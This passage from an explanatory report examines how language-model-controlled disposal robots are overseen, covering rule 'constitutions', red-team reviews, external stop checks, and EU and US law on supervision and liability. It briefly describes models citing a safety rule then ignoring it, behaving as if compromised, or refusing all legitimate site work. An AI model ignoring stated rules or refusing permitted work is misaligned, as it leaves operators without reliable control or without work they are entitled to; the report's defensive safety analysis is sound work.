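Another approach is for the software to start the model's prompt with a list of rules in ordinary language, which *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls a constitution. The Google DeepMind team generated rules automatically from hospital injury reports and from pictures of homes and offices that software had edited to add a danger, such as a chainsaw on a table.

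To apply the rules, the software gives the model the constitution, a picture, a description of the situation and an instruction, and prompts it to judge whether the instruction violates the constitution. In one example, a robot chef has to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model answered that this was a violation, cited the rule about fire hazards, and proposed turning the stove off first. Much like Grover's check, this is a separate question about the instruction, but it comes with written criteria for the answer.

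With the best constitution, the model agreed with people's judgements 84.3% of the time, more often than with human-written rules or no rules. Software that repeatedly amended the rules raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%. These are large improvements, but even with the best constitution the model would still disagree with people on 157 of every 1,000 instructions. The tests used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which dates from 2024, so a current model may do better with the same rules.

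A short, general constitution relies more on the model being well-intentioned, while the team found that a long, over-prescriptive one held up better when the model was adversarial or compromised. The team does not recommend one constitution for all robots, because laws, cultures and jobs differ. For example, picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg is reasonable for a demolition robot but alarming for a robot butler.

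For disposal, an obvious rule would be to consult an expert before handling an unfamiliar substance. Site staff can read, debate and change such a rule, which they can't do with the numbers inside a model. But the rule only works if the model recognises that a substance is unfamiliar. A reused drum with a solvent label looks familiar, so the rule would not apply even if the drum held something else. Someone also has to make sure that the software checks the rule before the robot moves, because a model can mention a rule from its prompt and then go back to planning its grasp without following it.

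In *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025) require a robot to identify hazards, assess and reduce the risks, and report its assessment to people. Beforehand, a person and two chatbots review a model of the robot's possible actions, challenge the assumptions behind each one, and add checks where an assumption could fail. In a simulated Mars mission, the gains from this review levelled off after about six rounds. ChatGPT suggested many changes but struggled to make them usable, so the person had to narrow them down.

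For a drum, such a review might find that "cut open the lid" assumes there is no flammable vapour. The team could then add an interlock that requires a safe gas reading before cutting, rather than relying on a language model to request one.

### Putting the stop outside the loop

A supplier might show a disposal team a conversation in which its model correctly explains why nobody should burn an unidentified drum. That would be good evidence that the model can recognise the danger, but poor evidence that a robot under its control would leave the drum alone. The system therefore needs a separate step that can stop the robot. Ordinary program code should query the model about whether a planned action is safe, keep the motors off until it receives an answer, and refer any "no" to a person. It should treat a missing or unclear answer as a "no".

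A "yes" answer should not permit any action, because it may be based on a misread label. The check can add a reason to stop, but it can't replace independent safety monitors or a person's authorisation. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports that the study's researchers likewise advise against letting language models be the only system controlling robots in industry and want independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine.

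The question put to the model would have to change for disposal work. Putting a knife in a toy basket is wrong in almost any home, but burning a toxic liquid may be a disposal robot's job. A model asked only whether it would carry out the instruction might refuse all the site's work, or approve all of it because the site is licensed. George Pappas, quoted in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, says robots need to recognise "when a reasonable request becomes dangerous because of what's in the room". More useful questions would be whether this drum's label, weight and gas reading fit the approved procedure, and what would happen if the label were wrong. The software should repeat these questions before each use of a burner, cutter or valve, since a drum can start to bulge after the robot has begun.

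Household trials can't supply failure rates for an industrial robot run by a language model. Origo's *Nyugtalanító kísérlet* (2026) cautions that RoboHarm used five staged scenes with one wording each and does not show how home or industrial robots behave. The robots at Pueblo followed programmed movements, so no language model could have chosen a harmful one. An industrial robot with a language model might also have interlocks that would block a dangerous action, and trained operators who would rarely ask for one. But its arm would be stronger and more reliable than a hobbyist's robot arm, so clumsiness would prevent fewer accidents.

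A disposal team could run its own version of these experiments with coloured water in labelled containers. Each dangerous instruction, such as pouring acid into the cyanide tank, should have a legitimate counterpart, such as pouring it into the neutralising tank. Grover's robot trials cost about $2.60 each. At that price, the 4,800 error-free trials needed to support a claim that the error rate is below one in 1,600 would cost roughly $12,500, plus staff time. The team would have to vary the containers, labels and wording, because 4,800 repeats of one scene would be good evidence only about that scene.

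## What law and standards require

Lawmakers have written much more detailed rules on whether a disposal robot is safe enough to sell and use than on who may order it to destroy something. From January 2027, European law will require that people be able to supervise and stop many autonomous machines, but it will not require a person to approve each item before a robot destroys it. The rules on ordering a disposal come from waste law, explosives law, professional standards and military policy. The people who wrote them mostly assumed that a trained person would do the work.

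### Supervising an autonomous machine in Europe

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. A manufacturer has to assess the machine's risks, meet the regulation's safety requirements, declare that it has done so, and put the CE mark on the machine.

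Part of the list concerns "autonomous mobile machinery", which performs its own safety functions and so can travel and work without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function, a remote device through which a supervisor receives information about the machine and can order it only to stop, start, or move to a safe position. The machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that call for intervention, and it must not be able to operate while the supervisory function is inactive.

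This is close to veto supervision, and it partly makes up for that method's dependence on a working link. But the regulation describes the surveillance as "non permanent", so the supervisor does not have to watch constantly and could be dealing with another robot while this one places a charge.

The device may accept orders only when the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. Read literally, this restriction also covers the order to stop, so a supervisor whose camera had failed could not use the device to halt the robot. The regulation separately requires most machines to have an emergency stop that works at all times. A sensible designer would also make the robot stop automatically if the video feed fails.

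The three orders do not include approving an individual item. A manufacturer that wants a person to authorise each item would probably have to treat that person as an operator with a separate control. The regulation allows this, and it requires dangerous controls to work only through a deliberate action.

The rule on starting comes closest to requiring approval. A machine may start, or restart after a stop, only when someone deliberately operates a control. But a machine in automatic mode may start, restart or change its operating conditions without anyone's intervention, if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. A robot could therefore be allowed to destroy 50 shells in a day after one press of a button, if the manufacturer could show that none of the blasts would endanger anyone.

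Several other requirements of the European Union address failures that have come up in earlier cases:

| Problem | Requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The link fails | The machine must not start unexpectedly or drop what it is holding | What to do with a leaking drum in the gripper |
| Someone is in the danger zone | The operator can check the zone, or the machine prevents a start; otherwise a warning must give people time to leave | How far the zone extends for a blast or a plume |
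| Someone sends a false command | The control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks, where the risks call for it | Whether this covers a bomb built to fool the camera |
| The approver gets tired | The design must minimise fatigue and avoid monitoring that needs lengthy concentration | How many approvals a person can give in a shift |
| The software keeps learning | The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space | Whether the task includes a list of permitted items |

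The manufacturer can settle the last point by listing the permitted munitions in the instructions, which define the machine's intended use. The instructions would then set operating limits. The manufacturer would still have to plan for foreseeable misuse, such as a crew feeding the robot a shell that is not on the list.

Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving software must also tell its operators what it is going to do and why, in a form they can understand. A request to "run procedure 14 on item 212" would be hard to defend under this rule.

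The requirements protect people much better than they protect the environment. The environmental requirements apply only to machinery for spreading pesticides. A robot could meet every requirement that applies to it and still be a poor choice for burning chemicals beside a river, so the site's environmental permit has to address that danger.

The regulation lets member states go further by setting their own rules to protect people who use machinery, as long as those rules do not allow changes to the machine that conflict with the regulation. A country could therefore require a qualified person to approve every detonation as a condition of using the robot rather than selling it.

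### Which software an outsider has to check

Manufacturers can certify most machines themselves. For a short list of riskier products, they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. Its assessors' pay must not depend on how many products they assess or what they conclude, and this rule explicitly covers its top managers.

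The list includes safety components and built-in systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions, if their behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving". For a built-in system, the outside assessment covers only that system, not the whole robot. The manufacturer can have the notified body examine a sample of the design, approve its quality-control system, or check a single machine. The last option would suit a disposal company that builds only one robot.

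A great deal depends on what counts as a safety function. The European Union defines it as a function that serves a protective measure, and whose failure could increase the risk that the measure is meant to reduce. A robot for destroying old shells might have three learned programs:

| What the program does | Safety function? | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the robot when a person comes near | Yes | A notified body, if the program is self-evolving |
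| Identifies the shell and chooses the charge | Probably not | The manufacturer |
| Blocks firing if the shell may contain a chemical agent | Yes | A notified body, if the program is self-evolving |

The second program makes the decisions that matter most for disposal, but it does the robot's ordinary work and isn't part of a separate protective measure. The manufacturer still has to deal with the program's errors, because faults in a control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. But nobody outside the company necessarily checks that the manufacturer has done this.

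The regulation also does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear which programs the term covers. Many recognition programs learn from thousands of pictures before sale and never change afterwards. A manufacturer could argue that such a program is no longer evolving, while a regulator could reply that machine learning produced its behaviour. A cautious manufacturer would involve a notified body anyway.

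These rules give manufacturers a reason to use simple instruments for safety functions. A scale that disconnects the firing circuit above a set weight doesn't use machine learning, so it avoids the special assessment for learned software. There are also engineering reasons to prefer fixed triggers like this one. But the incentive would be harmful if a manufacturer left out a useful learned check, such as the one for chemical shells, to avoid an outside assessment.

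### Human oversight and the 2026 change

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, reject or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The amount of oversight should match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

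The article also names automation bias and requires systems to help overseers stay aware of it. Skitka's results with trained students suggest that this protection is modest.

Being able to intervene is different from having to approve. A robot that destroyed each shell after a ten-second countdown could satisfy much of Article 14 if a trained supervisor had a clear picture and a working stop button. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. It generally forbids any action based on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. It has no such rule for destroying hazardous material.

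Even the general version of Article 14 no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended both laws. It moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's list of product laws where only a few of the act's articles apply, and Article 14 is not among them. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, gives the same interpretation.

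The European Commission must now write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in other products from August 2027 to that same date. The rules for high-risk uses that the act lists separately, such as certain police and employment uses, apply from 2 December 2027.

The change is meant to spare manufacturers from having the same product assessed twice. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, gives the example of a vision system that detects people near a machine. Without the change, its manufacturer might have needed separate assessments under the AI Act and machinery law. EUROGIP expects a single assessment in principle, but says the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

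The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on human oversight, accuracy, record-keeping, quality management and the reporting of serious incidents, among others. The list leaves out Article 26, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. From 2028 a manufacturer may therefore have to build a robot that people can oversee, but EU rules on AI would not require the disposal company to provide a competent overseer. General workplace law still requires employers to train people who use dangerous equipment, but training does not give those people the authority to refuse, as the Los Angeles bomb squad showed when it ignored the warning.

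The program that identifies shells may also fall outside the new requirements. Under the amended AI Act, a component can count as a safety component because its failure endangers people or property, as a wrong identification could. But the AI is high-risk under the product rules only if the product's own law also requires a third-party assessment, and it probably doesn't if the robot has no self-evolving safety function. A robot could then be exempt from the stricter rules because its manufacturer had fitted it with less safety software. The Commission could reduce this problem by listing programs that choose a disposal method among the products that need third-party assessment.

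Until August 2028, machinery law can apply without the added AI requirements. The amended AI Act lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in machinery during this period, provided they first adopt detailed rules and notify the Commission. A disposal company could use such a test to compare a robot's identifications with a specialist's, while the specialist still controlled every firing.

### Robots that these rules leave out

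The Machinery Regulation excludes several kinds of machine, and some of the most dangerous disposal robots are among them. If a company offered the following robots in the EU, the exclusions would probably work like this:

| Robot | Does the regulation apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An army or police bomb-disposal robot | No | It is specially designed for military or police purposes |
| The Barracuda sea-mine neutraliser | No | It is a military design |
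| A robot on Germany's floating munitions plant | Probably not | The exclusion covers machinery on seagoing vessels and mobile offshore units |
| A waste sorter at a nuclear site | Usually | The exclusion applies only if compliance could undermine nuclear safety |
| A commercial robot for clearing old shells on land | Yes | It is a civilian design |

The military exclusion depends on what the robot was designed for, not where it is used. A contractor who clears a building site with a surplus army robot could therefore be using a machine that never had to meet the regulation, while a robot built for civilian clearance would need the CE mark to do the same work.

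The nuclear exclusion is narrow, because a robot that can meet both machinery and nuclear requirements has to meet both. The exclusion might apply if the regulation's rules on emergency stops would make an arm halt while holding a radioactive item outside its shielding. Oldbury's sorter is outside the EU, so the British nuclear regulator's demand for a safety case matters more there.

The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It has no similar exclusion for police work, but its rules for high-risk AI probably still would not apply to a police bomb-disposal robot, because the Machinery Regulation does not cover the robot. The act also has a separate list of high-risk uses, but the police uses on it concern matters such as evaluating evidence and profiling suspects.

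A robot excluded from one law may still be regulated under other rules. Ships have maritime safety rules, nuclear sites need licences, and armed forces have their own safety boards. But the bodies responsible may not ask the same questions about learning software, and military assessments are often secret.

International standards have similar gaps. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, came out in a new edition in 2025. Its first part covers the robot, and its second covers the complete installation, including the tool, fencing and controls. The standard deals with crushing, unexpected movement, emergency stops and attacks on the software. It also requires ratings for safety functions, like the safety integrity levels used in chemical plants.

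However, the first part does not apply to military, police or underwater robots. It also leaves out the hazards of working in explosive atmospheres or nuclear environments, and of handling loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as acids. If a robot lifts a leaking drum, the standard can therefore help prevent the arm from hitting people, but it does not address the danger from the drum's contents.

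A standard also has limited legal force. Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine that follows a standard is presumed to comply, but only if the EU has listed the standard and only for the requirements it covers. In August 2026, EUROGIP reported that no such standards on AI in machinery were available. Until they are, manufacturers may use equivalent standards listed under the AI Act.

### The trained individual in American waste law

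US hazardous-waste rules address the question of who decides much more directly. Normally a company needs a permit to treat or destroy hazardous waste. Sections 264.1(g)(8) and 270.1(c)(3) of title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations make an exception for the immediate response to an explosives emergency, so that nobody has to wait for a permit while a bomb is lying in a street.

The exception applies only if a person qualified as an explosives or munitions emergency response specialist determines that there is an immediate threat. Section 260.10 defines this specialist as an individual trained in handling, transporting, making safe or destroying explosives or munitions. Military disposal technicians and civilians with similar training both meet the definition.

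A robot is not a trained individual in any ordinary sense. If a robot found a rusty shell, decided there was an emergency and destroyed it, the company could not safely rely on the emergency exception. Even if the robot was right, the company might have treated hazardous waste without a permit. The company would be in a much stronger position if a specialist had looked at the robot's pictures and reached the same conclusion.

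The definition gives a person a limited legal role. The specialist determines that a threat exists, which corresponds most closely to the decision to act now. The definition does not equate that determination with approving a particular charge at a particular moment. If a specialist declared an emergency over a pit of 30 unstable grenades, whether a robot could destroy them one after another would still depend on the specialist's procedures and on whether the work was still an immediate response.

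Once the immediate response is over, the ordinary rules apply again. A company that used the exception to clear a whole range over several months would be applying it far too broadly. An agency can issue a temporary emergency permit for up to 90 days. Longer projects generally need a full permit, although some federal clean-ups are exempt from the permit itself.

A full permit gives advance approval for the process, the quantities and the safeguards. The rules also require a detailed analysis of a representative sample of the waste before treatment. Sampling works well for 10,000 similar cartridges from one factory but badly for shells that have corroded differently in wet and dry ground, because no sample represents them all.

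The agency can add conditions it considers necessary to protect health and the environment. It could, for example, require a named specialist to approve each of the first 200 shells, and reduce the checks only if the robot's identifications matched the specialist's. This may be the easiest way to require human authorisation in the United States, since it needs no new law.

### Mine clearance and weapons policy

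International Mine Action Standard 09.30 covers explosive ordnance disposal in humanitarian mine clearance. The United Nations maintains these standards as a basis for national ones, and they become binding when a government adopts them or a contract requires them. Disposal here means everything from detecting and identifying an item to making it safe or destroying it, so it includes all four decisions described for the drum.

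The standard relies heavily on people's competence. The lowest level of qualification allows a person to destroy certain single items where they lie. Higher levels add moving munitions, destroying several together, and making a wider range of items safe. Improvised devices have a separate standard.

These levels are also a useful model for machines, because they tie permission to particular items and acts. A robot might be approved to place a charge beside one common type of mine, but not to lift a mortar round. But a qualified person is also assumed to have the judgement to recognise when an item is beyond their level. A robot that scores well on 20 types of mine has not shown that it can recognise a twenty-first as unfamiliar.

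A national authority that wants to allow automatic disposal would have to decide who must be qualified: the person who approves each item, the person who supervises several robots, or the person who wrote the procedure. The choice makes a large practical difference because one qualified person could approve perhaps 40 items a day but could write a procedure for thousands.

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use.

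The directive's exclusions include unarmed platforms, mines and unexploded ordnance. The exclusion for mines covers mines as weapons and does not clearly exempt a machine that attacks them. A robot that only searches for shells is an unarmed platform. One that destroys abandoned shells after a war uses explosives, but it is not obviously a weapon because it does not use force against an enemy.

Barracuda is a harder case because it carries a charge to an enemy mine during a conflict. If an operator selects the target, the vehicle resembles what the directive calls a semi-autonomous weapon, which generally does not need the special review. If the Navy removed the operator, the vehicle could need that review, but the directive would not automatically forbid it. The Navy's 2026 competition has a stricter approval rule than the directive.

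The Navy could change the requirement for human approval of mine destruction in its next competition without changing the directive. Anyone who wants to know whether a particular system needs that approval would therefore need to check the requirements for that system.

### One robot and 2,000 old shells

Suppose a company wants to clear 2,000 corroded artillery shells from a disused firing range where a developer plans to build houses. Its robot digs up each shell, identifies it, carries it to a steel chamber and destroys it with a small charge. The paperwork would differ between Germany and the United States:

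| Question | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Which certificate does the machine need? | The CE mark, with outside assessment of any self-evolving safety functions | No equivalent federal certificate before sale |
| Which permit does the work need? | A permit under the explosives act, and possibly an environmental permit for the chamber | Usually a hazardous-waste permit, and a federal licence or permit for the explosives |
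| Who signs? | The manufacturer, for the machine; qualified people take responsibility for the explosives | A senior officer of the operating company and the site's owner, on the waste permit application |
| What must the company or manufacturer record? | Safety-related software decisions and changes to the safety software | What waste the site received, how much, and how and when it was treated |

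The German certificate raises a difficult question if the contractor builds the system from parts, for example by adding a firing circuit to an ordinary tracked robot. The circuit creates a new hazard that the robot's manufacturer did not plan for. If that hazard also calls for new protective devices that require changes to the safety controls, the European Union treats the contractor as the manufacturer. The contractor must then assess the modified machine and declare on its sole responsibility that it complies.

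Replacing the recognition software might not count as a substantial modification, even if it makes the robot more dangerous. For example, a contractor could install a program trained on local shells that confuses smoke shells with high-explosive ones. This would be a substantial modification only if it required new protective devices and changes to the safety controls, or measures to keep the machine stable and strong, and the contractor could argue that it required neither. A change in what a disposal robot can recognise deserves a new assessment even if no one adds a guard.

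In the United States, the choice of permit depends partly on how fast the robot works. At 20 shells a day, it would destroy 1,280 of the 2,000 shells in the 64 working days of a 90-day emergency permit. The company should therefore apply for a full permit at the start, unless the work is part of an exempt federal clean-up. If the robot uncovered a leaking chemical shell on the second day, a specialist could still declare an emergency and deal with that shell separately.

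None of the signatures in the table applies to a particular shell. The Machinery Regulation does not require a person to confirm each disposal, and neither would Article 14, even if it applied directly. In Germany, the conditions of the explosives permit or the company's own procedure could require this confirmation. In the United States, the waste permit could. The company should ask the authorities whether confirmation is required before it designs the control panel, because adding an approval step later may mean changing the firing circuit and repeating its tests.

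#### If the robot makes a mistake

Suppose the robot mistakes a white phosphorus shell for an ordinary one, the chamber leaks, and the smoke injures a neighbour. A new EU product liability directive covers products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, the neighbour can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but generally has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A court presumes a defect if the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.

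The contractor may also be liable under national law, for example if it used the robot on shells outside the approved limits. In most US states, a company that uses explosives is liable for the harm the blast causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Having a person approve each shell would not remove that liability, but it might show that the company had been careful, which matters more in a negligence claim or a prosecution.

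The approver is usually an employee, so the employer normally pays for a negligent mistake they make in the course of the job. The approver can still lose their job or face criminal charges.

A manufacturer can still be liable where no standards exist. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm writing shortly before the Omnibus became law, advised manufacturers to avoid liability by basing their risk assessments on current technical standards and taking account of the state of science and technology. A manufacturer following that advice could hardly ignore Grover's results if it put a general-purpose AI model in control of a burner.

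#### Records that last long enough

The Machinery Regulation requires two kinds of log. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, software that performs safety functions must record data on its safety-related decisions, which must remain available for one year. A log of interventions and new versions of the safety software must remain available for five years after each upload. Manufacturers must also keep the technical documentation for at least ten years.

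The two logs exist only to show the authorities that the machine complies, so they may be of little use for reconstructing a disposal. The one-year log might record that the person detector was working when the robot fired. But if the identification program was not a safety function, the log need not record why the robot mistook a phosphorus shell for an ordinary one.

The AI Act requires manufacturers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. The Commission must add this requirement to machinery law, and could set a longer period for robots that destroy things.

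American permit holders must keep an operating record that describes the waste and gives its quantity, the method of treatment and the date. They generally keep this information until the site closes. A military unit that responds to a munitions emergency must record the date, the people responsible, the items and what happened to them, and keep that record for three years. These records would help an investigator find out what people believed they had destroyed, but not necessarily which picture or measurement had misled them.

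A mistake can easily go unnoticed until after the one-year log is deleted. If the robot classified a live shell as scrap metal in March 2028 and left it in the ground, the data could be gone by April 2029, but a builder might not hit the shell until foundation work began in 2030. The clearance contract should therefore require the company to keep the original pictures and sensor readings for at least as long as people may dig there.
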